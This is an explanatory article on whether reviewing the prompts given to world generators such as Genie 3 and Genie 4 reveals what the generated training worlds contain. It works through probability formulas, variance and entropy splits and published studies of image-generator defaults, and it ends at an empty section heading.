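# Whether auditing prompts is enough to know what a promptable world generator produces

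## World generators, the prompts that drive them, and what a prompt audit would check

A world generator is an AI model that turns a text description or a picture into an environment that a person or a software agent can move through. For example, a user might type "a fishing harbour in fog" and then steer through the harbour with the keyboard while the model generates the view. Researchers usually call these systems world models, a broader term for any model that predicts how an environment will change and how actions will affect it. Google DeepMind makes the Genie series of world generators. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling*, a survey by Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), treats the series as a milestone for general-purpose generators.

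One use developers have in mind is training AI agents that will later control robots or game characters. An agent could practise in thousands of generated worlds, with a language model writing the prompts. Whoever is responsible for the training needs to know what the worlds contain, such as whether there are people in them or how often it is dark. A *prompt audit*, in which people or a model examine only the prompts, takes less work than an *output audit*, which is an examination of the rendered worlds themselves, usually of a sample. A prompt audit is enough only if the generator follows its prompts closely, and reading the prompts can't show whether it does.

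### How a world generator works

A world generator produces video one frame at a time because the user's future actions are unknown. It generates the first frame from the prompt or uses a supplied picture. Then, many times a second, it takes the user's current action and generates the next frame. By contrast, an ordinary video generator takes one instruction and generates all the frames of a clip together, so what happens late in the clip can shape how it begins.

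Liu and colleagues write the step as

$$o_{t+1} \sim p_\phi(o_{t+1} \mid H_t, a_t, c_t)$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ is the next frame, $a_t$ is the action the user or agent has just taken, and $c_t$ is any other condition, such as text, an image or an edit. The history $H_t$ contains all the frames so far, plus the earlier actions and conditions. The model is $p_\phi$, where $\phi$ denotes its learned parameters.

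The text prompt is only one of these inputs. After sixty seconds at 24 frames per second, the history contains 1,440 frames, alongside a prompt of perhaps fifty words. How strongly the prompt still affects the last of those frames has to be measured.

The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws the next frame from a range of possible frames, so one prompt can lead to many different worlds. According to Liu and colleagues, most recent world models rely on diffusion, a method that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. A number called the random seed fixes the noise. A *render* is one world produced from one prompt with one random seed.

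Google's description of Genie 3 fits the formula. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain in the model's announcement, *Genie 3*, that it generates each frame from the world description, the user's actions and the whole trajectory so far. If the user returns to a place last seen a minute ago, the model has to recover it from what it generated then, and it has to do so several times a second as new inputs arrive. They call this a harder technical problem than generating an entire video, because inaccuracies tend to accumulate.

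Unlike some other generators, Genie 3 doesn't build an explicit 3D scene that an inspector can view from any side. It generates frames of the part of a room behind the camera only when someone turns around, so what a prompt produces depends partly on the route that person takes.

### Genie 3 and Genie 4

In December 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) presented Genie 2, which started its worlds from a single prompt image. Genie 3 followed on 5 August 2025 and took a text prompt instead. It ran at 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels) and 24 frames per second, and its worlds stayed largely consistent for a few minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute. In their workshop talk *Genie 3*, Ball and Spencer (2025) described it as the first foundation world model to allow real-time interaction at that resolution. Google DeepMind's product page, *Create your own worlds*, gives the frame rate as 20 to 24 frames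 per second.

Google announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026 as a preview for a small group of testers. On 18 November it opened the model to AI Ultra subscribers through Project Genie, an experimental service that runs in a web browser. According to Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, published the next day, developers can generate continuous worlds at 720p and 24 frames per second with sound, starting from a text prompt, a reference image or both. Users can also type changes while they explore, such as rain, a new character or a different camera angle.

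Accounts differ on how long a Genie 4 session lasts. At the preview, Google DeepMind's official page for the model, *Genie 4*, gave "a few minutes" of continuous interaction. The Indian Express reported that the model can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice its predecessor's limit. By the November launch, the official page gave about one minute of continuous interaction, according to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026). These figures could all be correct, since consistency and session length are different quantities and Google may have revised the page between preview and launch. One minute is the most recent figure and the safest to plan with. Genie 3 now runs longer than that, because Google raised its limit in Project Genie from 60 seconds to three minutes per generation, according to Google's *Genie 4 is now available*.

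### Why train agents in generated worlds, and why let a language model write the prompts

Training an agent in the real world is slow, and for some tasks dangerous. Google DeepMind's product page for Genie 3 mentions autonomous vehicles, which could practice in realistic traffic in a generated world without endangering anyone. Hand-built simulators also avoid the danger, but somebody has to build each one. A promptable generator removes that work in principle, and Ball and Spencer speak of "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments". Changing the world mid-session adds "what if" cases, such as a sudden change of weather, from which an agent might learn to cope with surprises.

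Parker-Holder and Fruchter tested the idea with SIMA, Google DeepMind's agent for 3D virtual settings. They generated worlds with Genie 3, set the agent several goals in each, and let it pursue them by sending navigation actions. Genie 3 did not receive the goals and simulated whatever followed from the actions. They present this as a test of compatibility, which does not show that an agent learns something useful in these worlds.

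An agent trained in a generated world learns from the frames and does not need to receive the prompt. If a prompt asks for a staircase but the frames show none, the agent gets no practice on stairs, even though the developer's records may list them.

An unlimited curriculum also requires a very large number of descriptions. Several of the sample prompts on Google DeepMind's Genie 4 page are over two hundred words long, and ten thousand prompts of that length would total two million words. No team will write that many by hand, but a language model can produce them in bulk and vary the place, time of day, weather or obstacles on request. Something close to this already happens within single sessions. In a robotics experiment, Google DeepMind had the language model Gemini 4 Argon plan a task and pass the steps to Genie 4 as text captions during rendering.

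### One prompt, from writer to episode

Suppose a developer wants a delivery robot to learn to cross cluttered rooms and instructs a language model to write ten thousand varied indoor scenes. One of them might read:

> Environment: a small-town veterinary clinic after closing time. Three empty cages stand along one wall, and a mop bucket stands by the door. No people. Character: a knee-high delivery robot carrying a tray.

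The two-part form follows Google DeepMind, which names the world and the character as the core elements of a Genie 3 prompt.

A prompt auditor reads the prompt, but other software may change it before it reaches the generator. The text the generator receives is called the *conditioning text*. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) reports that in Genie 4, Gemini, Google's family of AI models, adapts typed instructions to the current scene before applying them. A rewriter of this kind could add a cat asleep on the clinic's counter, or drop "no people" while rewording the sentence. Project Genie's built-in agent can also turn a user's description into initial visuals, in which case part of the description reaches the world through a picture made by another model.

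The prompt leaves nearly everything in the first frame open, including the colour of the floor, the height of the counter and what hangs on the walls. The generator has to fill in all of it, because a frame cannot have blank patches. *Unprompted detail* is content in a render that the prompt neither states nor implies. A dog in the corner counts, but a floor does not, because a clinic implies one. A *default* is the value a generator nearly always gives an attribute that the prompt leaves open, such as white tiles if nearly every render of the clinic has them. An *omission* is content that the prompt specifies and the render lacks, such as the mop bucket or one of the three cages.

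An *episode*, which is one continuous interactive session in a generated world, begins when the robot moves off. When the robot turns left, the model generates a wall that no earlier frame has shown, perhaps with a door to a back room. If the robot had turned right, the model would not have generated the door or the back room.

New text can also arrive during the episode. A user may type a change, and according to Google, Gemini can monitor the screen in Project Genie and trigger events automatically. An audit of the ten thousand starting prompts covers this text only if somebody logs it and adds it to the audit.

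Finally, the robot returns to the first wall, where there are now two cages instead of three. This is an example of *drift*, a change in a world during an episode that neither the prompt nor the actions taken call for. Google DeepMind lists drift among Genie 4's limitations.

### Why anyone would audit the prompts anyway

The obvious reason to audit prompts rather than worlds is that it saves time, though how much depends on the length of the prompts. A person who reads 250 words a minute can read ten thousand forty-word prompts in about 27 hours. Watching a one-minute episode of each world takes 167 hours, and that covers only one route through one render per prompt. If the prompts are two hundred words long, reading them takes 133 hours, and most of this saving disappears for a human inspector.

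The large saving comes from automation. A search for "knife" across two million words takes seconds, and a language model can sort the prompts by setting or time of day into a table that anyone can check against the text. A developer can also do all this, and remove or rewrite whatever looks wrong, before paying to render anything, whereas an output audit finds problems after that money has been spent.

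Google screens all model inputs and outputs in Project Genie for harmful content. This is a narrower aim than knowing the make-up of a training set, and Project Genie takes prompts from the public, but Google evidently sees a reason to check the outputs even after checking the inputs.

### Three claims inside one

The statement that a prompt audit suffices contains three claims, and each of them can fail while another holds.

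- The *presence claim*: what the prompts ask for appears in the worlds.
- The *absence claim*: what the prompts do not ask for does not appear.
- The *frequency claim*: shares among the prompts match shares among the worlds.

The presence claim fails when a render omits something the prompt asked for. To test the claim, a developer renders prompts that ask for cages and counts how many of the renders have them. The developer has to specify when in the render to check, because three cages can be there in the first frame and gone fifty seconds later. The developer also has to specify which text to check the render against. If a rewriter deleted the cages from the prompt, a generator that renders its conditioning text perfectly will still fail a test against the original prompt.

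The absence claim is worth testing only for a property that the auditor names in advance, such as people or weapons. Taken literally, it is false of every render, because no prompt lists everything in view. A developer relies on the narrower claim when they search ten thousand prompts for "knife", find nothing, and conclude that the worlds contain no knives. Prompts may either leave the property unmentioned or explicitly exclude it, and these cases need separate tests because a generator could treat them differently.

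Google's sample prompts for Genie 4 contain many exclusions. One specifies "exactly two axolotls, no more", and another, for a city street, says that "not all cars should be taxis". The second seems to correct a default that somebody had run into, though it could equally be a precaution. However, Google DeepMind reports that clear and legible text often appears only when the input description contains it. The lack of any text in a prompt is therefore fairly good evidence that the generated world will have no readable signs.

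The frequency claim can hold even when the other two fail. Suppose 300 of 1,000 prompts ask for a dog, and the developer renders each prompt once. If 60 of those 300 renders lack the dog and 60 of the other 700 contain one that nobody requested, 30 per cent of the worlds still have a dog. That may be enough for a developer who only wants the right mixture for training, but not for one who has to keep dogs out of particular worlds or wants to know whether an agent failed in the clinic because of a dog. If none of the prompts specifies an attribute, such as the floor colour in ten thousand indoor scenes, there is no requested share to compare with the output, and the generator's defaults determine the proportion of white-tiled rooms.

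## What a distribution of prompts implies about the worlds, in theory

A short formula from probability theory gives the mix of worlds that a set of prompts leads to. It requires two inputs, only one of which comes from the prompts.

### The share of worlds with a given property

One prompt can lead to many worlds, so the natural description of a generator is a conditional distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible world given the prompt. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2026) describes text-guided generators of all kinds this way, with $P_{X|T}$ denoting the distribution of the output $X$ given the text $T$.

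Now pick a property that a world either has or lacks, such as "a person is visible at some point in the first minute". The *conditional rate* $q(p)$ is the share of renders of prompt $p$ that have the property. Let $P(p)$ be the share of the prompt set that prompt $p$ makes up, which is one in ten thousand if there are ten thousand different prompts. The share of worlds with the property, $S$, is then

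$$S = \sum_p P(p)\, q(p)$$

To find how often generated worlds have a property, we multiply how often each prompt occurs by how often it produces the property, then add up the results. This is the law of total probability, and it holds for any generator.

A prompt audit gives $P(p)$ but not $q(p)$, which depends on how the developer trained the generator and on everything else that enters the world after someone writes the prompt: a rewriter's changes, a starting image, the random seed, and the agent's actions. The rate averages over all of these inputs. It also depends on how far into the episode one looks, since the prompt's influence can change over time.

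### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the developer with ten thousand indoor scenes for a delivery robot wants to know how many of the worlds contain people. All the figures in this example are invented. Five per cent of the prompts ask for a person. The other 95 per cent either leave people unmentioned or, like the prompt for the veterinary clinic, exclude them. The generator shows a person in 90 per cent of the renders whose prompts ask for one and in 8 per cent of the rest. If the developer renders each prompt once, the expected counts are:

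| | Person in the world | No person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for a person | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Prompt does not | 760 | 8,740 | 9,500 |
| All prompts | 1,210 | 8,790 | 10,000 |

The formula gives the same result:

$$S = 0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.08 = 0.045 + 0.076 = 0.121$$

People appear in 12.1 per cent of the worlds, more than twice the share that someone reading the prompts would expect. About 63 per cent of those worlds (760 of 1,210) come from prompts with no request for people. Such prompts produce people 8 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for prompts with a request, but they are nineteen times as numerous. With the other figures unchanged, worlds with unrequested people outnumber worlds with requested people whenever the first rate exceeds 4.7 per cent.

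This matters most to a developer who wants to keep people out of the generated worlds. Suppose they replace the 500 prompts that ask for a person with prompts like the other 9,500. A second audit would find no requests for people, but the generator would still put people in about 800 of the 10,000 worlds, only about a third fewer than before.

Sending the same prompts to a different generator would leave the prompt audit unchanged, but could change the share of worlds that contain people. A generator that shows people 98 per cent of the time when the prompt requests them and 1 per cent of the time when it doesn't would produce them in 5.9 per cent of worlds. One with rates of 90 and 30 per cent would produce them in 33 per cent.

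### When the prompts alone would be enough

The simplest sufficient condition is that $q(p)$ equals 1 for every prompt that asks for the property and 0 for every other prompt. The presence and absence claims then both hold, and the share of worlds with the property equals the share of prompts that ask for it.

The frequency claim needs less, because omissions and additions can cancel out, as they did in the example with the dogs. Write $m$ for the share of prompts that ask for a person, $q_1$ for the rate among those prompts and $q_0$ for the rate among the rest. The shares match when

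$$m(1 - q_1) = (1 - m)\, q_0$$

In the example, the generator omits 50 requested people. For the totals to match, it would have to add 50 people across the other 9,500 worlds, a rate of 0.53 per cent. The example's rate is about fifteen times that. Even if the two errors did cancel, it would be by luck, and they would stop cancelling as soon as the developer changed the proportion of prompts with people in them.

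A developer might already know the conditional rates, for instance from inspecting worlds that the same generator produced last month. The developer could then predict the new worlds by reading only the new prompts, but the prediction would still depend on that earlier inspection. The rates also have to apply to the new prompts. An 8 per cent average over clinics and storerooms may be a poor estimate for railway stations.

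*Deconstructing Generative Diversity* (Wu, Zhao and Liu, 2025) points out that diffusion models become nearly deterministic once the initial noise is fixed. If a developer records the seed and holds every other input constant, each prompt leads to essentially one world, and $q(p)$ is close to either 0 or 1. But the auditor still cannot tell which, because nobody can tell from the seed whether there will be a person behind the counter.

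### Bounds when nobody knows the unprompted rate

An auditor who does not know $q_0$ can still calculate a range for $S$. Economists call this *partial identification*. They find every answer that the data and their assumptions allow, instead of using a guess to pick one. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, illustrates it using a survey with missing answers. By the law of total probability, the share of the population that would give a particular answer is a weighted average of the share among people whose answers the researcher has and the share among people whose answers are missing. The second share could be anything from 0 to 1, so the population share lies in an interval as wide as the proportion of missing answers.

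For the worlds, suppose the auditor knows that requested people appear 90 per cent of the time but has no idea how often unrequested people do. Then $S$ lies between 4.5 and 99.5 per cent, which is hardly informative. If the auditor can also assume that the unprompted rate is somewhere between 0 and 10 per cent, the range shrinks:

$$0.045 + 0.95 \times 0 \;\le\; S \;\le\; 0.045 + 0.95 \times 0.10$$

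That is 4.5 to 14 per cent. This range is precise enough for a developer who can tolerate people in a fifth of the worlds, but not for one who needs them in fewer than a tenth. Both ranges rely on the 90 per cent figure, which no prompt audit can provide. With neither that figure nor a cap on the unprompted rate, $S$ could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

Reading more prompts will barely narrow the range of 4.5 to 14 per cent, because its width comes from ignorance about the generator. Manski separates statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however much data of the same kind a researcher collects. Reading a million prompts instead of ten thousand only gives a developer a more precise estimate of the share of the language model's prompts that include a person.

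The conclusion here depends mostly on the cap of 10 per cent, so the auditor needs a good reason for choosing it. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Some statisticians have doubted that worst-case ranges are worth reporting. Manski recounts that William Cochran, who with two colleagues had proposed a conservative treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, later judged the resulting error figures too large to be useful. That judgement seems fair for a prompt audit with no cap.

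### How much of the variation comes from the prompts

The share $S$ does not show how closely the worlds follow their prompts. For that, give each world a score $Y$ of 1 if it contains a person and 0 if it does not. The law of total variance splits the variance of the scores into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid p)] + \operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{E}[Y \mid p])$$

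The term $\operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid p)]$ is the average variance among renders of the same prompt, so it measures the uncertainty left after someone has read the prompt. The term $\operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{E}[Y \mid p])$ is the variance of the conditional rate from prompt to prompt. If every prompt that asks for a person has a rate of 90 per cent and every other prompt has a rate of 8 per cent, the values are

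$$0.106 = 0.074 + 0.032$$

Prompts explain about 30 per cent of the variance.

That percentage depends on the prompt set as well as the generator. If half the prompts asked for a person, the same generator would give 67 per cent.

It also depends on how the 8 per cent arises. Suppose that 8 per cent of the prompts that don't ask for a person always produce one, perhaps because they describe shops or waiting rooms, and the other 92 per cent never do. The table of counts doesn't change, but prompts now explain 96 per cent of the variance. This doesn't help the auditor who sorted the prompts by whether they ask for a person, because the prompts that trigger unrequested people are still mixed in with the rest. The auditor would have to know which kinds of scene trigger them.

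In language models, such percentages can differ widely between attributes of the same output. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked twelve models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each. The prompt explained 36 per cent of the variance in how original the ideas were, but only 4 per cent of the variance in how many ideas a model gave. For the number of ideas, the choice of model explained 51 per cent, and repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt accounted for 34 per cent. They had expected the prompt to have little effect on the number of ideas, because none of the prompts addressed it. Attributes that world prompts leave open, such as the floor colour, are in a similar position. Still, ten versions of one request to a language model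 are only indirect evidence about generated worlds, and more varied requests might well have raised the prompt's share.

Making this split requires several outputs from each prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how sensitive language models are to wording, used one run per test item and wording. Its estimate of the effect of wording therefore includes run-to-run variation, and the study treats that estimate as an upper bound. A developer who renders each prompt once has the same problem.

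Entropy offers a second way to make the split, and it also works for properties with many possible values, such as the type of room. It measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has zero. Jalali and colleagues use the decomposition

$$H(X) = H(X \mid T) + I(X;T)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about a world drawn from the whole collection when its prompt is unknown. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid T)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the prompt is known, which Jalali and colleagues call model-induced diversity. The mutual information $I(X;T)$ is the uncertainty that knowing the prompt removes, and it corresponds to what they call prompt-induced diversity. Their Conditional-Vendi score estimates this kind of split for whole outputs.

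For a yes-or-no property with rate $q$, the entropy is

$$h(q) = -q \log_2 q - (1-q) \log_2 (1-q)$$

In the example, taking $X$ to be whether a world contains a person and $T$ to be whether its prompt asks for one, the three quantities are:

- $H(X) = h(0.121) \approx 0.53$ bits
- $H(X \mid T) = 0.05 \times h(0.90) + 0.95 \times h(0.08) \approx 0.41$ bits
- $I(X;T) \approx 0.13$ bits

The last two add up to 0.54 only because of rounding. By this measure, the prompt removes about 24 per cent of the uncertainty, compared with 30 per cent by variance. The percentages differ because entropy and variance measure uncertainty on different scales.

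Neither measure accounts for whether the generator follows the prompt. If a generator showed people in exactly those worlds whose prompts do not call for them, the prompt would explain all of the variance and remove all of the uncertainty. An auditor who assumed each world matched its prompt would still be wrong about every world.

### What a prompt audit does support

Prompts alone can limit how far the worlds will change when a developer edits the prompt set and leaves everything else as it was. The limit uses the *total variation distance*, which Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, define as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For an old prompt set $P$ and a new one $P'$, it equals

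$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_p |P(p) - P'(p)|$$

If a developer replaces 300 of ten thousand prompts, $d$ is at most 0.03.

The result is that the share of worlds with any given property changes by at most $d$. To prove it, write the old share minus the new one:

$$S - S' = \sum_p [P(p) - P'(p)]\, q(p)$$

The shares in each set add up to 1, so the total share lost by the prompts that became rarer equals the total gained by those that became more common. Both totals are $d$. Because $q(p)$ is between 0 and 1, the prompts that became rarer contribute between 0 and $d$ to the sum, and the others contribute between $-d$ and 0. The sum therefore lies between $-d$ and $d$. This holds for every property, so the total variation distance between the two distributions of worlds is also at most $d$.

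In the example, a developer looks at worlds to measure the starting share of 12.1 per cent. After replacing 300 prompts, the developer knows that the new share lies between 9.1 and 15.1 per cent, without rendering any of the new prompts.

A developer who knows more about the generator can tighten the limit. Polyanskiy and Wu explain that passing two distributions through the same noisy process usually brings them closer together. The distance afterwards is at most the original distance multiplied by Dobrushin's coefficient, which is the largest total variation distance between the outputs of any two inputs. For the presence of a person, the coefficient is $0.90 - 0.08 = 0.82$, so replacing 3 per cent of the prompts can change the share of worlds with a person by at most about 2.5 percentage points. For entire worlds, the limit barely tightens, because a clinic prompt and a forest prompt lead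 to worlds with practically no overlap, which makes the coefficient close to 1.

A weakness of the bound is that it compares exact texts. Two fresh batches of ten thousand prompts may have none in common, even if the same language model wrote both from the same instructions. Then $d$ equals 1 and the bound allows any change. The auditor can get a smaller distance by sorting the prompts into categories and comparing those, but the bound then holds only if all the prompts in a category have the same conditional rate. For example, five per cent of the prompts in each batch might ask for a person, but the second batch might have waiting rooms where the first had storerooms, and the generator may add people to waiting rooms more often. The bound is therefore better suited to tracking edits to an existing set of prompts than to approving a new one.

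"Everything else" covers more than the generator. The rewriter, any starting images and the way the agent moves must also stay the same. The last condition is hard to meet during training, which is meant to change how the agent behaves. Once a robot learns to open doors, it will enter back rooms that the generator never had to produce before, and some of those rooms may have people in them.

### What happens when the generator changes

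An update to the generator replaces each rate $q(p)$ with a new rate $q'(p)$. The change in the share of worlds then has two parts:

$$S' - S = \sum_p [P'(p) - P(p)]\, q(p) + \sum_p P'(p)\, [q'(p) - q(p)]$$

The sum that contains $P'(p) - P(p)$ comes from editing the prompts, and $d$ still limits it, but no comparison of prompts limits the sum that contains $q'(p) - q(p)$, which comes from the update. If the developer keeps every prompt and an update raises the unprompted rate from 8 to 15 per cent, the share of worlds with people rises from 12.1 to 18.75 per cent while $d$ stays at zero. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls the first kind of change, in the inputs, covariate shift and the second, in the conditional distribution, concept shift.

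An experiment on image generators shows the second kind. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, gave the same prompts to four generations of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download. They combined 20 occupations with five wordings, such as "a photo of a {occupation}", and used the same 20 random seeds and the same settings throughout, which made 2,000 images per model. None of the prompts specified a gender. Software that classifies faces labelled 77.0 per cent of the oldest model's images as male. The figures for the next three models were 77.3, 81.0 and 70.1 per cent.

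A prompt audit would have given the same result for all four models. The overall share did not differ detectably between the first and second models, but it was 10.9 percentage points lower in the fourth than in the third. Some occupations also changed in opposite directions, which the overall share doesn't show. Teachers were 76–83 per cent male in the three older models and 45 per cent in the newest, while pilots went from 80–88 per cent to 98 per cent. The face classifier may have made errors. Gupta and Brown checked it on only 50 images, and its labels matched those of one of the two researchers on 48. But its errors would have to differ greatly between models to produce changes as large as those for teachers. The experiment involves still images and models that users choose by name, so it can't show how much an update to a world generator would matter.

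Changes to the prompts and to the generator can also offset each other. Suppose the developer doubles the share of prompts with people from 5 to 10 per cent in the same month that an update halves the rate at which people appear unprompted, from 8 to 4 per cent. The share of worlds with people rises only from 12.1 to 12.6 per cent. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) separates such changes by switching each part of the process from old to new in every possible order and averaging each part's effects. Applied to these numbers, the method attributes a rise of 4.2 percentage points to the prompts and a fall of 3.7 points to the generator. The calculation requires the conditional rates from before and after the update, so someone must have inspected worlds both times.

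A developer who downloads a model can keep the same copy indefinitely, but one who uses the generator over the internet depends on the provider. Evidence from language models suggests that providers change what they serve without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 online language model services from ten providers over more than four months. The checks requested a single token, which is a word or fragment of a word, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to it. They found nine likely changes across 14 services at Fireworks and none across 19 at OpenAI. The test is sensitive enough that some of these changes may not have been noticeable to users.

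*Silent Updates* (2026) notes that a published evaluation may no longer describe the model that customers receive. Conditional rates measured before an unannounced update go out of date in the same way, and the developer could not tell this from the prompts.

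## What image generators add when the prompt is silent

The worked example used an invented rate of 8 per cent for people no prompt had asked for, but researchers have measured real rates of this kind for image generators. Still pictures are easy to produce by the hundred, and a *judge model*, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures in place of a human inspector, can check them all. The findings apply most directly to worlds whose first frame comes from an image generator.

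### Objects, attributes and relations

Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, divide unprompted content into three kinds. They call all of it hallucination, a term from language model research for output that comes from a model's prior knowledge or biases instead of its input.

- *Object hallucination* adds things that the prompt does not mention. A request for a bowl of apples produces apples and oranges, or a horse arrives with a rider.
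- *Attribute hallucination* fills in a property that the prompt leaves open. "A doctor" produces a man in a white coat, and "a wedding cake" produces a tall, white, tiered one.
- *Relation hallucination* connects things that the prompt only lists. "A man and a dog" produces a man walking a dog on a leash.

Kasaei and Rohban count any attribute the prompt does not imply as a hallucination, even the colour of a floor, so by their definition nearly every picture contains one. For attributes, it is more useful to measure how often each value appears.

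Added objects break the absence claim, and filled-in attributes are a problem for the frequency claim. Relations are easy to overlook because they don't change which objects are present. Suppose the prompt for the veterinary clinic mentions a mop bucket and a door, and the generator always puts the bucket in front of the door. An auditor who lists the objects in the prompt and in the render will find the same ones, but the robot learns that doors are usually blocked.

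The paper argues for a way of classifying errors and contains no measurements.

### How GRADE measures an open attribute

Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, measured attributes on a large scale. The newest of the 12 image generators they tested date from 2024, so their figures are now history, but the method would work on any generator. For the concept "cookie", it runs as follows:

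1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, writes six prompts that mention a cookie without describing it. Three use familiar settings, such as "a cookie during Christmas festivities", and three use strange ones, such as "a cookie in a volcano crater".
2. The image generator produces 100 images from each prompt.
3. GPT-4o writes questions about attributes that the prompts leave open, such as "What is the shape of the cookie?", and lists the possible answers. There are about four questions per concept.
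4. GPT-4o, now acting as the judge model, answers each question for each image. Images that match none of the listed answers drop out, usually because the generator failed to draw a cookie at all.
5. The shares of the remaining answers go into a formula for *normalized entropy*.

The formula is

$$\hat{H} = \frac{H(P)}{\log_2 |V|}$$

Here $H(P)$ is the entropy of the shares in bits, and $|V|$ is the number of possible answers. Dividing by $\log_2 |V|$, the highest entropy those answers allow, puts every attribute on the same scale, whether it has two values or sixteen. A score of 0 means all the images share one value, and 1 means every value is equally common.

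Rassin and colleagues applied this to 100 everyday concepts and 405 concept-attribute pairs, using 60,000 images from each generator, 720,000 in all.

To check the judge, they also had three crowd workers answer the question for each of 1,000 images, and GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 90.2 per cent of them. On a further 1,800 images of cakes, agreement ranged from 88 to 99.5 per cent depending on the generator. An auditor would have to correct for such errors before reporting the share of images with a property, especially a rare one, since a judge that errs on one image in ten can report a property that none of the images has.

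### What the 720,000 images showed

The average score was 0.57 with all six prompts for a concept pooled and 0.44 within a single prompt. For an attribute with two values, those scores correspond to splits of about 86 to 14 and 91 to 9. Pooled averages for individual generators ranged from 0.47 for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev to 0.64 for some older models.

Few attributes score close to these averages. In most of the generators, scores cluster near both ends of the scale, so some attributes hardly vary and others vary almost freely. For example, every rug that FLUX.1-dev generated in a palace was patterned, for a score of 0, while the positions of its neon signs in a retro diner scored 0.99. The colours of its cars in a dealership were in between, at 0.78.

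Rassin and colleagues call a value a default when it appears in at least 80 per cent of the images. In their cookie example, 98 per cent of the cookies were round. SDXL, another Stable Diffusion model, drew 99.6 per cent of its detectives as men, and every clock from FLUX.1-schnell was analogue. Depending on the generator, 39 to 56 per cent of the 405 pairs had a default when the prompts were pooled, and 49 to 70 per cent had one within single prompts. Across the pooled prompts, 76 to 90 per cent of concepts had at least one default.

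In the entropy decomposition, the average uncertainty about an attribute is 0.57 before the prompt is known and 0.44 afterwards, so knowing the prompt removes about 23 per cent of the uncertainty. None of the six prompts mentions the shape of the cookie, but the settings still influence it. A Christmas scene, for example, makes a tree-shaped cookie more likely. An auditor could learn this much from the prompt only if they already knew which settings produce which shapes.

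GRADE measures how evenly the values are spread, which matters for predicting worlds but is a poor guide to realism. A low score is therefore not necessarily a fault. A generator that drew square, triangular and round cookies equally often would score 1, even though real cookies are mostly round.

### Where the defaults come from

People who caption photographs seldom write "yellow banana", because the colour seems too obvious to mention. Linguists call this *reporting bias*. A generator trained on such captions learns to associate "banana" with yellow bananas, and produces them when a prompt doesn't specify the colour.

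To test this explanation, Rassin and colleagues used three versions of Stable Diffusion trained on images from LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. They picked 50 concept-attribute pairs and found up to 150 captions per concept that mentioned the concept but not the attribute. They then compared the original pictures with new ones generated from the same captions. The originals scored 0.64 to 0.65 and the generated images 0.62 to 0.68. The total variation distance between the two sets of shares averaged only 0.10 to 0.13. With prompts that did not come from LAION, it rose to 0.17 or 0.18.

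This suggests that defaults can be predicted from the training data without rendering anything. The predictions would be far better than guessing, though at a distance of 0.18 the predicted share of some value, or group of values, is off by 18 percentage points. This method also requires examining the training images and captions, which goes beyond auditing prompts.

Generators that followed their prompts more closely tended to have stronger defaults. The variety score correlated at 0.8 with the share of images that had no valid answer, most of which lacked the requested concept. Larger models also scored lower on variety, with a correlation of −0.7. The comparison covered only 12 models, from three families that differ in training data and design, and Rassin and colleagues draw no causal conclusion. If the pattern holds more widely, a developer who switches to a generator that follows prompts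 more closely will get more of what the prompts ask for, but less variety in everything else.

### Newer measurements, with people as judges

*Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, November 2025) reports a comparison that relied on human raters. The researchers first tested whether people can judge variety at all. They showed raters two sets of pictures, constructed so that the right answer was known, and asked which was more varied or whether the two were equal.

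When the question did not name an attribute, raters were right 30.0 per cent of the time with sets of four pictures and 26.7 per cent with sets of eight, which is no better than guessing. Naming the attribute raised the figures to 82.5 and 53.3 per cent. When raters also had to count the different values before answering, accuracy on sets of eight reached 77.9 per cent.

Output audits also need a list of attributes to check. Without one, an inspector who looks through a folder of renders to see whether they "vary enough" will probably learn very little. Even with a list, neither people nor GRADE can measure an attribute that nobody thought to include.

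The main study used 86 concept-attribute pairs, such as apples and their colour. Together with the pilot tests, it collected 24,591 judgements. Of the five generators compared, Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 were each either more varied than the other models or not significantly different from them. The older Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 were not significantly more varied than any other model, and Albuquerque and colleagues interpret these results as progress.

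This result is hard to reconcile with GRADE, where the newest models were among the least varied and FLUX.1-dev shared the lowest pooled score. But Flux 1.1 is a different version from FLUX.1-dev, and ranking five models doesn't show how varied each one is. The study also gives no share of defaults that could replace the range of 39 to 56 per cent. It is still unclear whether image generators are becoming more or less varied.

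### Separating the prompt's share from the generator's

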